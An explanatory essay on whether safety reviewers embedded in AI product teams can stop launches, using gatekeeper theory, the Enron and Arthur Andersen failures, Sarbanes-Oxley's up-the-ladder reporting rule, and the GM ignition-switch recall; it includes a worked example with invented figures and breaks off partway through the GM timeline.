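# Can safety staff embedded in AI product teams stay independent enough to stop launches?

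## What gatekeepers are, and why being an employee changes the job

In corporate law, a gatekeeper is someone whose approval or cooperation a company needs before it can act, and who can prevent wrongdoing or harm by withholding it. The usual example is an auditor who refuses to certify a company's accounts. AI companies employ people with a comparable task, who test a new model or product for dangers and tell the company whether it is safe to release. Many are embedded reviewers, employees who work inside the group that builds the product or report to its managers. Lawyers, accountants and engineers have held similar posts for decades, and much of what scholars know about whether such people can stop their employers comes from those professions.

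Suppose a reviewer at an AI company finds, a week before a release, that the new model will help a user break into hospital computers. Fixing the problem would take a month. The reviewer's manager is responsible for the release date and also decides the reviewer's rating, bonus and promotion. The reviewer can write a memo, ask for a postponement, refuse to sign the release form, or take the matter to someone above the manager. Which of these would work depends on the company's rules, but whether the reviewer tries any of them depends partly on what the reviewer could lose.

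### Outside gatekeepers

Gatekeeper theory began with outsiders, such as the accountants and lawyers of a fraudulent company. In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold such people liable for misconduct they might be able to prevent, though they are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries. Kraakman used the term "gatekeeper liability" for cases where they could disrupt the misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman's conditions for imposing this liability include that direct penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers and that the market gives gatekeepers too little reason to act on their own, according to lecture slides from QWAFAFEW (2007), a society of finance professionals.

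A gatekeeper's main tool is the power to withhold goods, services or help. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, added that this power's value against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around honest gatekeepers". A company whose auditor refuses to sign can look for another auditor. The refusal stops the company only if other auditors would also refuse, or if the law requires that particular auditor's signature.

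An auditor may turn down a paying client to avoid legal liability or to protect its reputation. John Coffee's account in *Understanding Enron* (2002) centres on reputation. He describes auditors, securities analysts and attorneys as "reputational intermediaries", professionals who stake their own reputations on a company's information. An auditor with many clients and a long future should not risk its reputation for one client's fee. *Whistleblowers Under Dodd-Frank* (2011) illustrates the resulting power with a start-up seeking capital. In the example, the investors' decision depends on the accountant's approval, so an accountant who withdraws it shuts the company out of the market.

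The pledge fails when gatekeepers have little enough to lose, or enough to gain, by going along with management. Coffee attributes the failures around Enron, the energy company whose accountants approved its misleading books, to a fall in the expected penalties for going along and a rise in the rewards. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) observe in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that outside compliance advisers also want a reputation for diligence with the public and for leniency with the managers who hire them. Auditors' reporting record suggests that being off the company's payroll is not enough to make gatekeepers object often. Since 1995, United States law has required auditors to tell the securities regulator about violations that a client fails to correct. They reported only 29 violations from 1995 to 2003, although there were almost 12,000 registered public companies at the end of 1999.

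### Gatekeepers on the payroll

That last figure comes from Sung Hui Kim's *Inside Lawyers* (2016), one of a series of articles on in-house counsel, the lawyers employed by the company they advise. Their position is close to that of an embedded reviewer. The State Bar of California (2025), in an opinion on the ethics of in-house counsel, quotes a court that describes the lawyer as both the company's employee and its attorney.

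An auditor who loses one client still has others, but an inside lawyer has only one client. Kraakman compared a gatekeeper's power to withhold services with an employer's power to dismiss. When the gatekeeper is an employee, the gatekeeper and the employer each have one of these powers over the other. In the hospital example, the reviewer can hold up a release by withholding a signature, but the manager responsible for that release can eventually end the reviewer's employment.

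The threat of dismissal is only part of the pressure. Kim (2005), in *The Banality of Fraud*, attributed lawyers' tolerance of fraud less to venality than to situations that distort ordinary people's judgement. The 2016 article sorts these pressures by role. As employees, inside lawyers feel pressure to obey their managers. As faithful agents, they come to see matters as their client's managers do, and as team players, they conform to the group. A safety reviewer could face all three pressures in one week, with a manager who wants the form signed, a sincere belief that the company's product will do good, and colleagues who have worked through several weekends to finish it.

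Being an employee also makes it easier for a gatekeeper to find out what is going on. A 2008 article by Kim, as summarised by the Law Department Management Blog, separates the capacity and willingness to monitor a client from the capacity to prevent misconduct. In-house lawyers do well on monitoring because they have easier access to people and facts, and because looking into a problem early can save them work later. Stopping misconduct is harder, and Kim sees unwillingness to intervene as the greatest obstacle, well ahead of lack of information. Kim's main example is the General Motors lawyers who knew of problems with a dangerous ignition switch.

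### Access against independence

The case for embedding is strong. An embedded reviewer sits in the design meetings, reads test results as they arrive and knows which engineers have doubts. A hazard found at the design stage may take an afternoon to remove, without a confrontation. An outside assessor is more likely to come in when the product is finished and the release date is set, and to see only what the company chooses to share.

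Research on lawyers gives this argument some support. Kim (2021), in *Do Lawyers Make Good Gatekeepers?*, reviewed studies from accounting and finance. The evidence was mixed, but on balance it suggested that general counsel, companies' chief lawyers, are effective gatekeepers despite their conflicts of interest. Thinner evidence on outside lawyers suggested that they may press clients less and act more as neutral assessors of risk. *The Tournament of Influence*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, likewise describes a perception that inside lawyers are more effective than private firms and more aligned with the business.

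In Kim's review, general counsel appear willing to police serious illegality, but they also tolerate a good deal of aggressive and perhaps unethical conduct. Releasing a model with a known hazard may break no law, which would put it in the area where inside gatekeepers have been more permissive. An older survey is consistent with this. Of the 787 lawyers John Heinz and colleagues studied in 1995, 20 percent of those in large firms had at some time refused an assignment that conflicted with their personal values, compared with 9 percent of inside lawyers. However, refusing an assignment is only a rough proxy for stopping misconduct, and inside lawyers may receive fewer assignments that they can refuse.

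In 2005, Kim proposed keeping the lawyer inside the company but changing who controls the lawyer's career. A committee of independent directors would oversee the legal department, the law would protect inside lawyers from retaliation, and companies would limit these lawyers' stock pay or design it to reduce conflicts. The legal scholar Lawrence Hamermesh objected that senior managers would no longer confide informally in the general counsel. A manager in legal trouble, Hamermesh argued, talks more freely to a close friend than to a policeman and is more willing to take a friend's advice. Hamermesh preferred milder measures, such as encouraging chief executives to consult independent directors about the general counsel's appointment and pay, and having those directors meet regularly in private with the general counsel.

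Kim replied that lawyers also get information from formal meetings and from people who took no part in the wrongdoing, as well as from a wrongdoer's informal confidences. At WorldCom, a telecommunications company, the head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, first learned of the accounting fraud from a manager in the wireless division, who complained that corporate accounting had taken $400 million out of his reserve account to raise reported income. Kim accepts that more independent lawyers might hear fewer confidences, but expects their greater willingness to act to outweigh that loss, though neither side has direct data.

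For safety reviewers, the balance probably depends on the hazard. Test results and logs exist whether or not the engineers like the reviewer, and a company can require staff to share them, so Kim's argument is strongest for hazards that show up in those records. But an engineer who suspects a test was too easy may never tell the reviewer if the team sees that person as a policeman.

### When does it pay to object?

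Under a simple rule, a gatekeeper objects when the expected loss from staying silent exceeds the expected loss from objecting. Let *p* be the chance that the problem later comes to light and people blame the gatekeeper, and *L* the loss if that happens. Let *q* be the chance that the gatekeeper loses the client or the job by objecting, and *C* the loss if that happens. The gatekeeper then objects if *p* × *L* is greater than *q* × *C*.

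The figures below are invented. The outside firm has 100 clients, each worth $5 million in future profit. The employee has $600,000 of unvested stock, which the company will hand over only if the employee stays until a set date.

| Invented figures | Outside firm | Employee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that objecting costs the client or job (*q*) | 50% | 20% |
| Loss in that case (*C*) | $5 million: one client | $700,000: the stock, plus $100,000 of pay while looking for work |
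| **Expected cost of objecting** | **$2.5 million** | **$140,000** |
| Chance of blame after silence (*p*) | 5% | 2% |
| Loss in that case (*L*) | $300 million: 60 clients leave | $1.5 million of later earnings |
| **Expected cost of silence** | **$15 million** | **$30,000** |
| Result | Object | Stay silent |

The firm objects even though it has an even chance of losing the client, because staying silent would put 60 clients at risk to keep one. The employee is less likely to lose the job than the firm is to lose the client, but the job is a far larger share of what the employee has. Blame is also less likely to reach the employee, because several people approve a release and the newspapers will name the company.

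Small changes reverse both results. If the firm's client also starts buying consulting services, raising its value to the firm to $40 million, the expected cost of objecting rises to $20 million and the firm keeps quiet. Coffee explains gatekeeper failure in this way. If the employee's stock has already vested, the expected cost of objecting falls to $20,000 and the employee speaks up. The employee also speaks up if an independent committee controls dismissals and cuts the chance of losing the job to 4 percent, which lowers the expected cost to $28,000. Kim's proposals on stock and board oversight address these two factors. An escalation duty, which requires reviewers to take unresolved concerns to a higher level, would raise the expected cost of silence, because a reviewer who broke it would be easier to blame. With these figures, the chance of blame would have to rise from 2 percent to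 a little over 9 percent for the duty alone to make the employee speak up.

The sum includes only the gatekeeper's own gains and losses, so harm to the hospital's patients counts only to the extent that someone later blames the reviewer. It also leaves out conscience, though some people object even at a clear loss to themselves. Donald Langevoort's *Gatekeepers, Cultural Captives, or Knaves?* (2019) summarizes research on ordinary dishonesty as showing that people cheat less than cold calculation would predict but more than common ethical norms allow.

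Langevoort doubts that gatekeepers usually see the problem clearly and then decide, as the rule also assumes. At first, they may not notice that a decision has an ethical side. When warning signs arrive, they play them down, partly because they would rather not know; psychologists call this ethical fading. By the time they recognise the trouble, they are often deeply involved, and a cover-up may follow. A reviewer in this state concludes that the hospital attack was an unrealistic test and never compares $30,000 with $140,000. Experiments on biased judgement support the general pattern, although Langevoort concedes that they are poor at showing how much people know at the time. Langevoort also worries about excusing too much. In interviews with two British researchers, elite London solicitors said openly that ethics had little bearing on their work beyond not enabling unlawful conduct.

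### Capture and the powers of a reviewer

Capture happens when a reviewer comes to serve the people under review, or to share their view. The decision rule describes capture through pay, which includes more than stock. Amy Winecoff (2024), in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, points out that if a company promotes people only for their contributions to core products, those who work on risk fall behind. Social ties can capture a reviewer even when their pay is secure. Winecoff recounts that Enron's auditors, who worked for a separate firm, celebrated birthdays in the office with Enron's staff and went on holiday with them. Capture through information is harder to notice from the inside. A reviewer may be well paid and not close to the product team, yet still judge the product from results that the team selected.

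Each form needs a different remedy. If a board committee sets the reviewer's pay, the reviewer may still be missing test results. Direct access to the test systems would help with that, but not with the influence of friendship. Kim similarly argues that changing reporting lines, the chains of managers who set a person's pay, promotion and dismissal, cannot remove the pressure to get along with colleagues.

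Independent judgment is also of little use if the reviewer has no power over the release. Companies can grant a reviewer one or more of four powers. The weakest is the power to advise. Product leaders may reject advice, so the reviewer has to persuade them, and Kim warns that managers desperate enough to consider wrongdoing may not be open to persuasion. A power to delay holds the release for a fixed time or until someone completes a test. In the hospital example, a one-month delay would allow enough time for the repair, but a three-day delay would only postpone the argument. A veto stops the release, and the product's leaders cannot overrule it. A right of appeal moves the decision to the board of directors, who are not responsible for the release date. It helps only if the directors will hear the reviewer without the manager's permission and have time to act before the launch.

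Of these, the veto comes closest to what Kraakman meant by a gatekeeper, because the company cannot act without the reviewer's cooperation. But even a veto has the weakness Kraakman identified. A company can get around an honest reviewer by giving the file to a colleague, classing the release as a minor update that needs no review, or having an executive override the reviewer's recommendation. Winecoff found that AI risk teams in early 2024 often lacked even the authority to require changes and had to look for product teams willing to cooperate.

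### The Three Lines Model

Many large companies divide this work according to the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, last revised in 2020. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Jonas Schuett (2022) explains how the model would apply to AI developers. The first line is the researchers and product managers who build the system and also manage its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who give the first line expert advice and monitor and challenge how it handles risk. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether these arrangements work and reports to the board.

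In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 percent said that their organisation followed the scheme. Schuett nevertheless found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and in 2022 neither the big technology companies nor the medium-sized AI laboratories appeared to have adopted it. Schuett cites critics who find weaknesses in all three lines. Companies have often rewarded people in the business for putting profit ahead of reducing risk, and internal audit depends on the skill and experience of the people who do it. The risk staff may work so closely with the business that they adopt its appetite for risk. They may also lack the expertise to challenge the business, and may not realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Critics also complain that the scheme is bureaucratic and costly, and that it gives a false sense of security because it spreads responsibility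 over so many people.

Depending on the company, an embedded reviewer belongs to the business or to its risk staff, and in the model both are part of management. Internal audit reports directly to the board, but it examines whether the review process works, not whether a particular AI model should launch.

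## Enron: objections that were bypassed, and the reporting rule that followed

Enron had most of what the Three Lines Model calls for. A chief accounting officer and a chief risk officer reviewed unusual deals, more than 250 in-house lawyers advised on them, and an outside firm, Arthur Andersen, audited the accounts and reported to a committee of the board. Some of these people recognised the problems that came to light in late 2001, weeks before Enron went bankrupt, and a few had objected more than two years earlier, but the deals went ahead.

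### What the partnerships hid

Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could keep debts off its balance sheet by placing them in an independent entity. An outside owner had to control the entity and put in at least 3 percent of its assets, at real risk of loss. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, created and managed two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that traded with Enron, and his subordinate Michael Kopper managed a third, Chewco. Some of these arrangements failed the independence test, so Enron had understated its debt by more than $500 million a year. Others appeared to insure Enron's investments. If an investment lost $40 million, an entity called a Raptor owed Enron $40 million, and Enron reported no loss. But the Raptor's main asset was Enron's own stock, so Enron was in effect insuring itself, and the Raptor could not pay when the stock fell. Powers, Troubh and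 Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, concluded that such deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters, and that Fastow personally made at least $30 million from the partnerships.

These three directors investigated for Enron's board, with about three months and no power to compel outsiders to talk. One of them, Herbert Winokur, chaired the board's Finance Committee, whose own oversight was in question. Batson (2003), in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, had more time and drew on sworn testimony. But he asked only whether there was enough evidence to put a claim before a jury or judge, so his conclusions about individual lawyers, who denied wrongdoing, are not findings that they broke the law.

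### Lawyers in the business units

James Derrick, Enron's general counsel, saw himself mainly as the administrator of the law department, according to Batson's reports as quoted in ABA Journal's *Enron Lawyers in the Hot Seat*. He relied on the general counsel of each business unit to manage its transactions, and few questions about the partnerships reached him. Fastow's unit, Global Finance, had its own general counsel, who owed a professional duty to Enron as a company but worked every day with Fastow's staff on his deals.

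Batson suggests that some of the lawyers came to think of the officers as their clients. Others saw their job as carrying out a decision or answering a narrow question about it, not advising on whether it was wise. Powers and colleagues learned that the head-office accountants and lawyers who drafted Enron's public disclosures generally deferred to Global Finance on the partnerships, because its staff were the ones who knew the details. These accountants and lawyers did not work for Fastow, but relying on his staff for information still compromised their independence.

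Some warnings also never got beyond the legal department. In August 2000, an in-house lawyer named Stuart Zisman wrote to two senior colleagues about the Raptors. He had expected them to hold a mixture of good and bad investments, but most had turned out to be bad, and he warned that this might lead people to believe that Enron was "cooking" its books. Batson found that the in-house lawyers never discussed their concerns about the Raptors with the board. In March 2001, the Raptors needed another 12 million Enron shares, worth more than $600 million. The lawyers looked for a way to avoid asking the board for the shares, and found an old resolution that they read as giving management the authority to provide them.

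### Jordan Mintz and the missing signatures

The board had allowed Fastow to sit on both sides of these deals on condition that Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, and Richard Buy, the chief risk officer, reviewed every transaction with the LJM partnerships. Fastow told the Finance Committee that the deals also needed the approval of Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president. Each deal had an approval sheet for the signatures, much like a product release form.

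Three senior people could each refuse to sign, but each relied on someone else. Skilling told investigators that he would sign if Causey and Buy had signed. Causey thought his main task was to check that the right people in the business unit had signed. In at least 13 transactions with LJM2, the people negotiating for Enron reported directly or indirectly to Fastow, who managed LJM2. The approval sheets came with boxes already ticked, and some deals closed before anyone had completed the form. Robert Rasmussen, a law professor, described a similar pattern to the ABA Journal, in which lawyers and accountants each assume that the other group has approved a deal.

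Enron's treasurer, Jeff McMahon, complained to Skilling about the conflict in March 2000. He wrote in his notes for the meeting that he was negotiating against Fastow, his own boss, and that resisting Fastow affected people's bonuses. Skilling remembered discussing only McMahon's pay. Soon afterwards McMahon accepted a transfer away from the partnerships, and his successor, who also reported to Fastow, designed the first Raptor.

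Jordan Mintz, who had been a tax lawyer for 18 years, became general counsel of Global Finance that October. In the files, he found approval sheets that Skilling had not signed. According to his testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2002), Mintz raised the missing signatures with Buy and Causey and proposed going to Skilling. Buy replied that he "wouldn't stick [his] neck out", and both men told Mintz that Skilling was very fond of Fastow. Mintz sent Skilling a memo anyway in mid-May 2001. After about a week without a reply, he had his secretary call Skilling's secretary to arrange a meeting, and again some days later. Skilling's office did not respond.

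Mintz also hired Fried Frank, a law firm with no connection to the partnerships, to take a fresh look. In June 2001 the firm questioned some of Enron's past disclosures and suggested that a board committee review whether the deals had been fair to Enron. Powers and colleagues found no sign of such a review.

Other evidence is less flattering to Mintz. In January 2001 he wrote to colleagues that Fastow expected Skilling to shut down LJM if Skilling learned how much Fastow had earned on one deal. Mintz added that the lawyers needed to be "creative" to avoid a stark disclosure. Batson also cites emails by Mintz to support a finding that officers, with the help of in-house lawyers, deleted some transactions from a presentation to the Audit Committee. In these transactions, Enron had bought back assets it had sold to LJM2. Several directors later testified that the buybacks would have made them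 suspicious.

Mintz spent weeks pursuing a signature, though the deals could close without it. According to Batson's evidence, he also knew facts that might have swayed the directors, but he did not share them with the board. Going to the board would have meant bypassing Fastow, Skilling and probably Derrick on a matter that two senior executives had just advised him to leave alone.

### The inquiry after Sherron Watkins's letter

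Skilling resigned on 14 August 2001. The next day Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow, sent an anonymous letter to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, who was returning as chief executive. She wrote that Enron might "implode in a wave of accounting scandals" and identified the Raptors as the worst problem. A week later she met Lay, gave him a longer version of the letter and advised him not to have Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main outside law firm, investigate, because it had worked on the deals.

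Lay and Derrick chose Vinson & Elkins and agreed with the firm that it would make only a preliminary inquiry, to decide whether a full one was necessary. The firm would not question Andersen's accounting advice or examine individual LJM transactions in detail. Its lawyers interviewed eight Enron officers, six of whom were executive vice presidents or higher, and two Andersen partners. They spoke to no former employees, and interviewed Watkins only after completing their initial review.

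In their written report, dated 15 October, the lawyers acknowledged "bad cosmetics" and a serious risk of litigation, but advised against a wider investigation. The next day Enron announced a $544 million charge from its dealings with LJM2 and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. It filed for bankruptcy less than seven weeks later. Powers and colleagues judged that the scope and method of the lawyers' inquiry had largely determined its result. They found the worst problems in the Raptors only by examining the transactions and consulting accountants, two steps that Enron and the law firm had ruled out.

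Vinson & Elkins had a lot at stake. Enron paid the firm $36.4 million in 2001, and it had worked on about 66 of the special-entity deals since 1997. Derrick had practised there for 20 years. Batson reported evidence that the firm did not fully disclose its role in the deals or its own earlier concerns, some of which resembled Watkins's.

Derrick defended the choice of Vinson & Elkins at a House hearing, saying that the firm could start quickly, whereas one new to the deals would have needed a long time to understand them (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *The Financial Collapse of Enron*, 2002). Joseph Dilg, Vinson & Elkins's managing partner, testified that Enron had not asked the firm to review its own work, and that executives already knew about Watkins's main concerns and were dealing with them. At a criminal trial in 2006, the partner who had helped run the inquiry denied that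 he had been prepared to conduct a whitewash, according to the Herald-Standard's *Outside law firm probed complaints*.

Derrick's point about speed is fair, but it explains only the choice of firm. Lawyers who knew the deals well could still have brought in an independent accountant or talked to junior staff. The inquiry also came too late to prevent the deals. By August 2001 Enron had completed every step of the Raptor deals except terminating them, so even a thorough inquiry could only have exposed the losses sooner.

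Watkins kept her job, although the law gave her little security. On 24 August, another Vinson & Elkins lawyer advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

### Carl Bass and the client who wanted him replaced

Carl Bass's position was the closest to that of someone who reviews AI launches. He was a partner at Arthur Andersen and belonged to its Professional Standards Group, which advised the firm's auditors on difficult accounting questions. The auditors who dealt with Enron were on a separate team under David Duncan in Houston. That team's success depended on keeping Enron happy, and it could overrule Bass's group.

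Members of the group had been uneasy about Fastow's partnerships from the start. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen emailed Duncan about the plan for the first one: "Conflicts of interest galore." He also asked why any director would approve it. In February 2000 John Stewart wrote to Bass about the structure that became the Raptors, saying he believed the entity had no substance. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* dates Bass's own complaints to 1999 as well. Bass later testified that Andersen had taken him off the audit of an Enron subsidiary that year because Enron found him "too rule-oriented", according to Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules*.

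In 2000 Bass questioned a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a deal with Blockbuster, the video rental chain, to deliver films on demand. Then two of the four Raptors ran short of money, and Enron proposed to cover their losses with the surplus in the other two. Bass, Stewart and Neuhausen concluded that the accounting rules required Enron to treat each Raptor separately. Duncan's team disregarded their advice. It later approved a different solution, which Bass also disagreed with, saying it was not a "substantive fix".

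Enron, whose accounts Bass was judging, complained about him in March 2001. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes a line from an Andersen executive's handwritten notes: "Client sees need to replace Carl." Bass's own unit, the standards group, agreed to Enron's request and took him off Enron matters.

The directors who might have backed him did not know how deep the disagreement was. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and suggested that a special committee of Enron's board examine whether the LJM deals were fair. A slide for the meeting described the judgements behind Enron's accounting as "extreme". A similar slide that Andersen presented to Enron's Audit Committee a week later used the word "significant" instead, although notes indicate that Duncan may have said "extreme" aloud. Batson found no evidence that Andersen ever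 told the committee how serious its internal concerns were. Duncan's notes for a presentation to the same committee a year earlier included an assurance that Andersen was "on board" with the company's positions, and that the directors would hear about it if it was not.

Andersen could have afforded to lose Enron. The chairman of the House subcommittee put its 2001 billings to Enron at $54 million, roughly 0.6 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. By the simple rule for when gatekeepers object, a firm with so much to lose elsewhere should have backed Bass. However, the partners who dealt with Enron depended on it for their careers far more than the firm depended on it for revenue. They were also defending advice that the firm had sold, including advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, for which it had charged $5.7 million on top of its audit fees. Andersen had also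 taken over much of Enron's internal audit work in the 1990s, so one firm supplied both the third line and the outside check on it. An email about the February 2001 meeting noted that Enron's fees might reach $100 million a year.

After Enron collapsed, a jury convicted its auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice by destroying documents. The firm stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but little of the firm was left by then.

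Nearly a decade later, the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reported that the Texas accountancy board had revoked the licences of Bass and another former Andersen partner over their work as Enron auditors. The case against Bass concerned audits he had carried out, not his advice on the standards group. Many accountants regarded him as a hero. A professor of corporate governance told CBS News that boards rarely revoke licences over flawed audits unless the accountant was complicit or showed total disregard for the rules.

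Congress and the new audit regulator addressed both weaknesses in Bass's position. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 required a second partner to review and approve each audit report of a public company. Since about 2010, the regulator's standards have barred a firm from releasing the report until a qualified reviewer outside the audit team approves it, which gives that reviewer a veto. The Act also made the board's audit committee, instead of management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, although executives can still complain about a reviewer.

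### Section 307 and the duty to report up

Section 307 of the same Act ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, to make lawyers report evidence of serious violations to people higher in the company, but it did not give lawyers a veto. The SEC adopted the rule, known as Part 205, in January 2003. It covers in-house and outside lawyers who practise before the SEC on a company's behalf, including those who advise on the company's SEC filings. The rule would have covered Mintz because he worked on Enron's disclosures to shareholders, but not Watkins and Bass, who were accountants.

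The duty begins when a lawyer has credible evidence of a "material violation", meaning a significant breach of securities law or fiduciary duty, or something similar. The violation may be past, present or about to happen. The evidence must be strong enough that a prudent and competent lawyer could not reasonably fail to conclude that a violation was likely. If reasonable lawyers could disagree about that, there is no duty to report. Mintz once described the decision to omit Fastow's earnings from a shareholder document as a "close call", and a lawyer today could use those words to explain why the duty never arose. It would be harder to call hiding the buybacks from the Audit Committee a close call.

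A lawyer with such evidence must promptly tell the company's chief legal officer, and may also tell the chief executive. Junior lawyers satisfy the rule by telling their supervising lawyer, who then takes on the duty. The chief legal officer must look into the matter and tell the lawyer the outcome. At Enron, the report would have gone to Derrick, who had received few such questions. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling these executives would be futile may report directly to the board's audit committee.

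The lawyer must then judge whether the company's response is adequate. A response is adequate if it leads the lawyer to reasonably believe that there was no violation, or that the company has taken suitable steps to stop or remedy it. The company can also have another lawyer review the evidence, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee. This response is adequate if the company substantially carries out the reviewer's recommendations, or if the reviewer advises that a lawyer could properly offer a "colorable" defence, meaning one with some plausible basis.

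The inquiry into Watkins's letter shows how much depends on this last option. Lay and Derrick selected Vinson & Elkins, so the firm could have qualified only with the directors' consent. The firm reported that the Raptor accounting was creative and aggressive, but that nobody it interviewed considered the accounting technically wrong. It would have had to go only slightly further to say that Enron had a plausible defence.

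If the lawyer does not receive an adequate response within a reasonable time, they must report the evidence to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors, or the full board. The rule does not specify a number of days. A company may also create a special compliance committee of independent directors in advance, and a lawyer who reports to it has no further duty to assess the response. If the directors respond inadequately, the lawyer must tell those who received the report why the response is inadequate, but need not go any further. A lawyer who believes that the company dismissed them for reporting may inform the board.

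Reporting outside the company is optional. A lawyer may give the SEC confidential information without the company's permission to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm to the company or investors. The lawyer may also do so to stop the company from lying to the SEC in an investigation, or to repair the harm from a violation in which the company used the lawyer's services. The rule does not extend this permission to disclosures to the press or the public.

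The American Bar Association revised Rule 1.13, part of its own model for state ethics rules, in August 2003. The rule covers lawyers for organisations of every kind, but requires them to act only when they are more certain.

| | Part 205 | Model Rule 1.13 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Lawyers practising before the SEC for companies that issue securities | Lawyers for any organisation, where the state has adopted the rule |
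| What triggers it | Credible evidence that a material violation is likely | Knowledge of a violation likely to injure the organisation substantially |
| Who hears first | Chief legal officer, alone or with the chief executive | A higher authority, unless the lawyer reasonably thinks this unnecessary for the organisation |
| When the board hears | After an inadequate response, or at once if telling executives would be futile | When the circumstances warrant it |
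| Telling outsiders | Optional, to the SEC | Optional, if the board fails to address a clear violation and substantial injury to the organisation is reasonably certain |

Rule 1.13 applies only if the lawyer knows of the wrongdoing. A lawyer who suspects a fraud and avoids finding out more may never know enough for the rule to apply, though a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances. State versions of the model rule also differ. California's, for example, omits the permission to tell outsiders.

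### The proposal for noisy withdrawal

The SEC's original proposal, in November 2002, went further by requiring what lawyers call noisy withdrawal. If the directors failed to respond and a serious violation was continuing or about to occur, an outside lawyer would have had to resign and notify the SEC within one business day that the reason was "professional considerations". The lawyer would also have had to disown any potentially misleading filing they had helped prepare. An in-house lawyer could have kept the job, but would have had to stop working on the matter and disown any such filing in the same way.

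The notice would not have described the violation, but an investigator would have known where to look. The proposal was attractive because a board that ignored its lawyer would have faced a consequence outside the company, and executives would have known this when the lawyer first raised the problem. The American Bar Association and many law firms objected that it would turn lawyers into informants and that clients would stop confiding in them. A sudden resignation with a notice to the SEC could also have badly damaged a company that had done nothing wrong.

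In January 2003 the SEC proposed an alternative that would have required the company, rather than the lawyer, to report the lawyer's withdrawal publicly. The SEC never adopted either version, so Part 205 requires lawyers to report only within the company, though they may choose to go further.

### Has the rule changed what lawyers do?

The SEC has hardly enforced the reporting rule, known as Part 205. In a speech in March 2022, Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, criticised how little the agency had used it in nearly two decades. The best-known case on similar facts relied on other provisions, because the events took place in 2002, before the rule was in force. In 2004 John Isselmann, general counsel of the manufacturer Electro Scientific Industries, agreed to pay $50,000 after failing to tell the audit committee about legal advice that undermined an accounting entry, which had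 turned a quarterly loss into a profit. Isselmann had tried to raise the advice at a meeting, but a senior executive cut him off.

Lawyers may be following the rule despite the small number of cases. When it works well, a lawyer tells the general counsel, the company corrects a draft, and nobody outside hears of it. The rule may also make an awkward conversation easier, because lawyers can tell a manager that the law requires them to report the problem. But confidentiality also hides failures, and only the SEC can enforce Part 205, because investors have no right to sue under it. The studies of general counsel that Kim reviewed do not isolate the effect of Part 205.

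There are good reasons to doubt that the rule made a large difference. The SEC almost never enforces it, so it adds very little to the penalty a lawyer can expect for staying silent. The duty to report also starts only once the lawyer has recognised the evidence for what it is. If Langevoort is right that people explain away early warning signs, many lawyers will sincerely believe they have nothing to report.

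Enron's lawyers already had a duty similar to Part 205's when Zisman wrote the memo and Mintz's calls went unanswered. Texas Rule 1.12 required a lawyer who learned of serious wrongdoing by a client's officers to take reasonable steps to remedy it, and listed referral to a higher authority as one such step. Batson used the rule as one basis for possible malpractice claims against Enron's lawyers. Part 205 is stricter about when lawyers must tell the board, and it also applies to lawyers who have strong evidence but are not certain.

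## General Motors: why in-house lawyers did not escalate the ignition-switch defect

Part 205 covers breaches of securities law and fiduciary duty, so a lawyer who learns of a dangerous product may have nothing to report under it. Lawyers at General Motors (GM) spent years handling claims over crashes in which the airbags failed to open. The company's general counsel, Michael Millikin, says he first heard of the cause in February 2014, the month GM began recalling the cars.

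GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses in under three months. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) described many employees who knew some of the facts but none who took responsibility for acting on them.

### How the switch disabled the airbags

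In the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and some related models, the spring that helps hold the ignition switch in position was too weak. A driver's knee or a bump in the road could move the key from "run" to "accessory", the position for using the radio with the engine off, while the car was moving. This was especially likely if the key ring was heavy. The engine then stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which made a crash more likely. The airbags also could not inflate, which made a crash more dangerous.

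A design with a stronger spring had existed since 2001. Rodney O'Neal, chief executive of Delphi, which made the switch, told a Senate hearing in July 2014 that the GM engineer Ray DeGiorgio had wanted the key to turn smoothly, as in a European car, and that this required a softer spring. O'Neal thought the difference in cost was insignificant. Most of the dates below come from the hearing record in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015) and from Valukas (2014), *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*.

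| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | DeGiorgio approves a switch that turns far more easily than GM's own specification allows |
| February 2005 | GM warns dealers, but not customers, that drivers may turn off the engine by accident |
| July 2005 | Amber Marie Rose, aged 16, dies in Maryland in a Cobalt whose airbag does not open |
| April 2006 | DeGiorgio approves a stronger spring but keeps the old part number |
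| February 2007 | GM's legal department files a police report that links the switch to the airbags |
| October 2010 to April 2013 | Outside lawyers warn GM four times that it may face punitive damages |
| April 2013 | Evidence in a lawsuit shows that GM had changed the switch |
| February 2014 | GM begins the recall |

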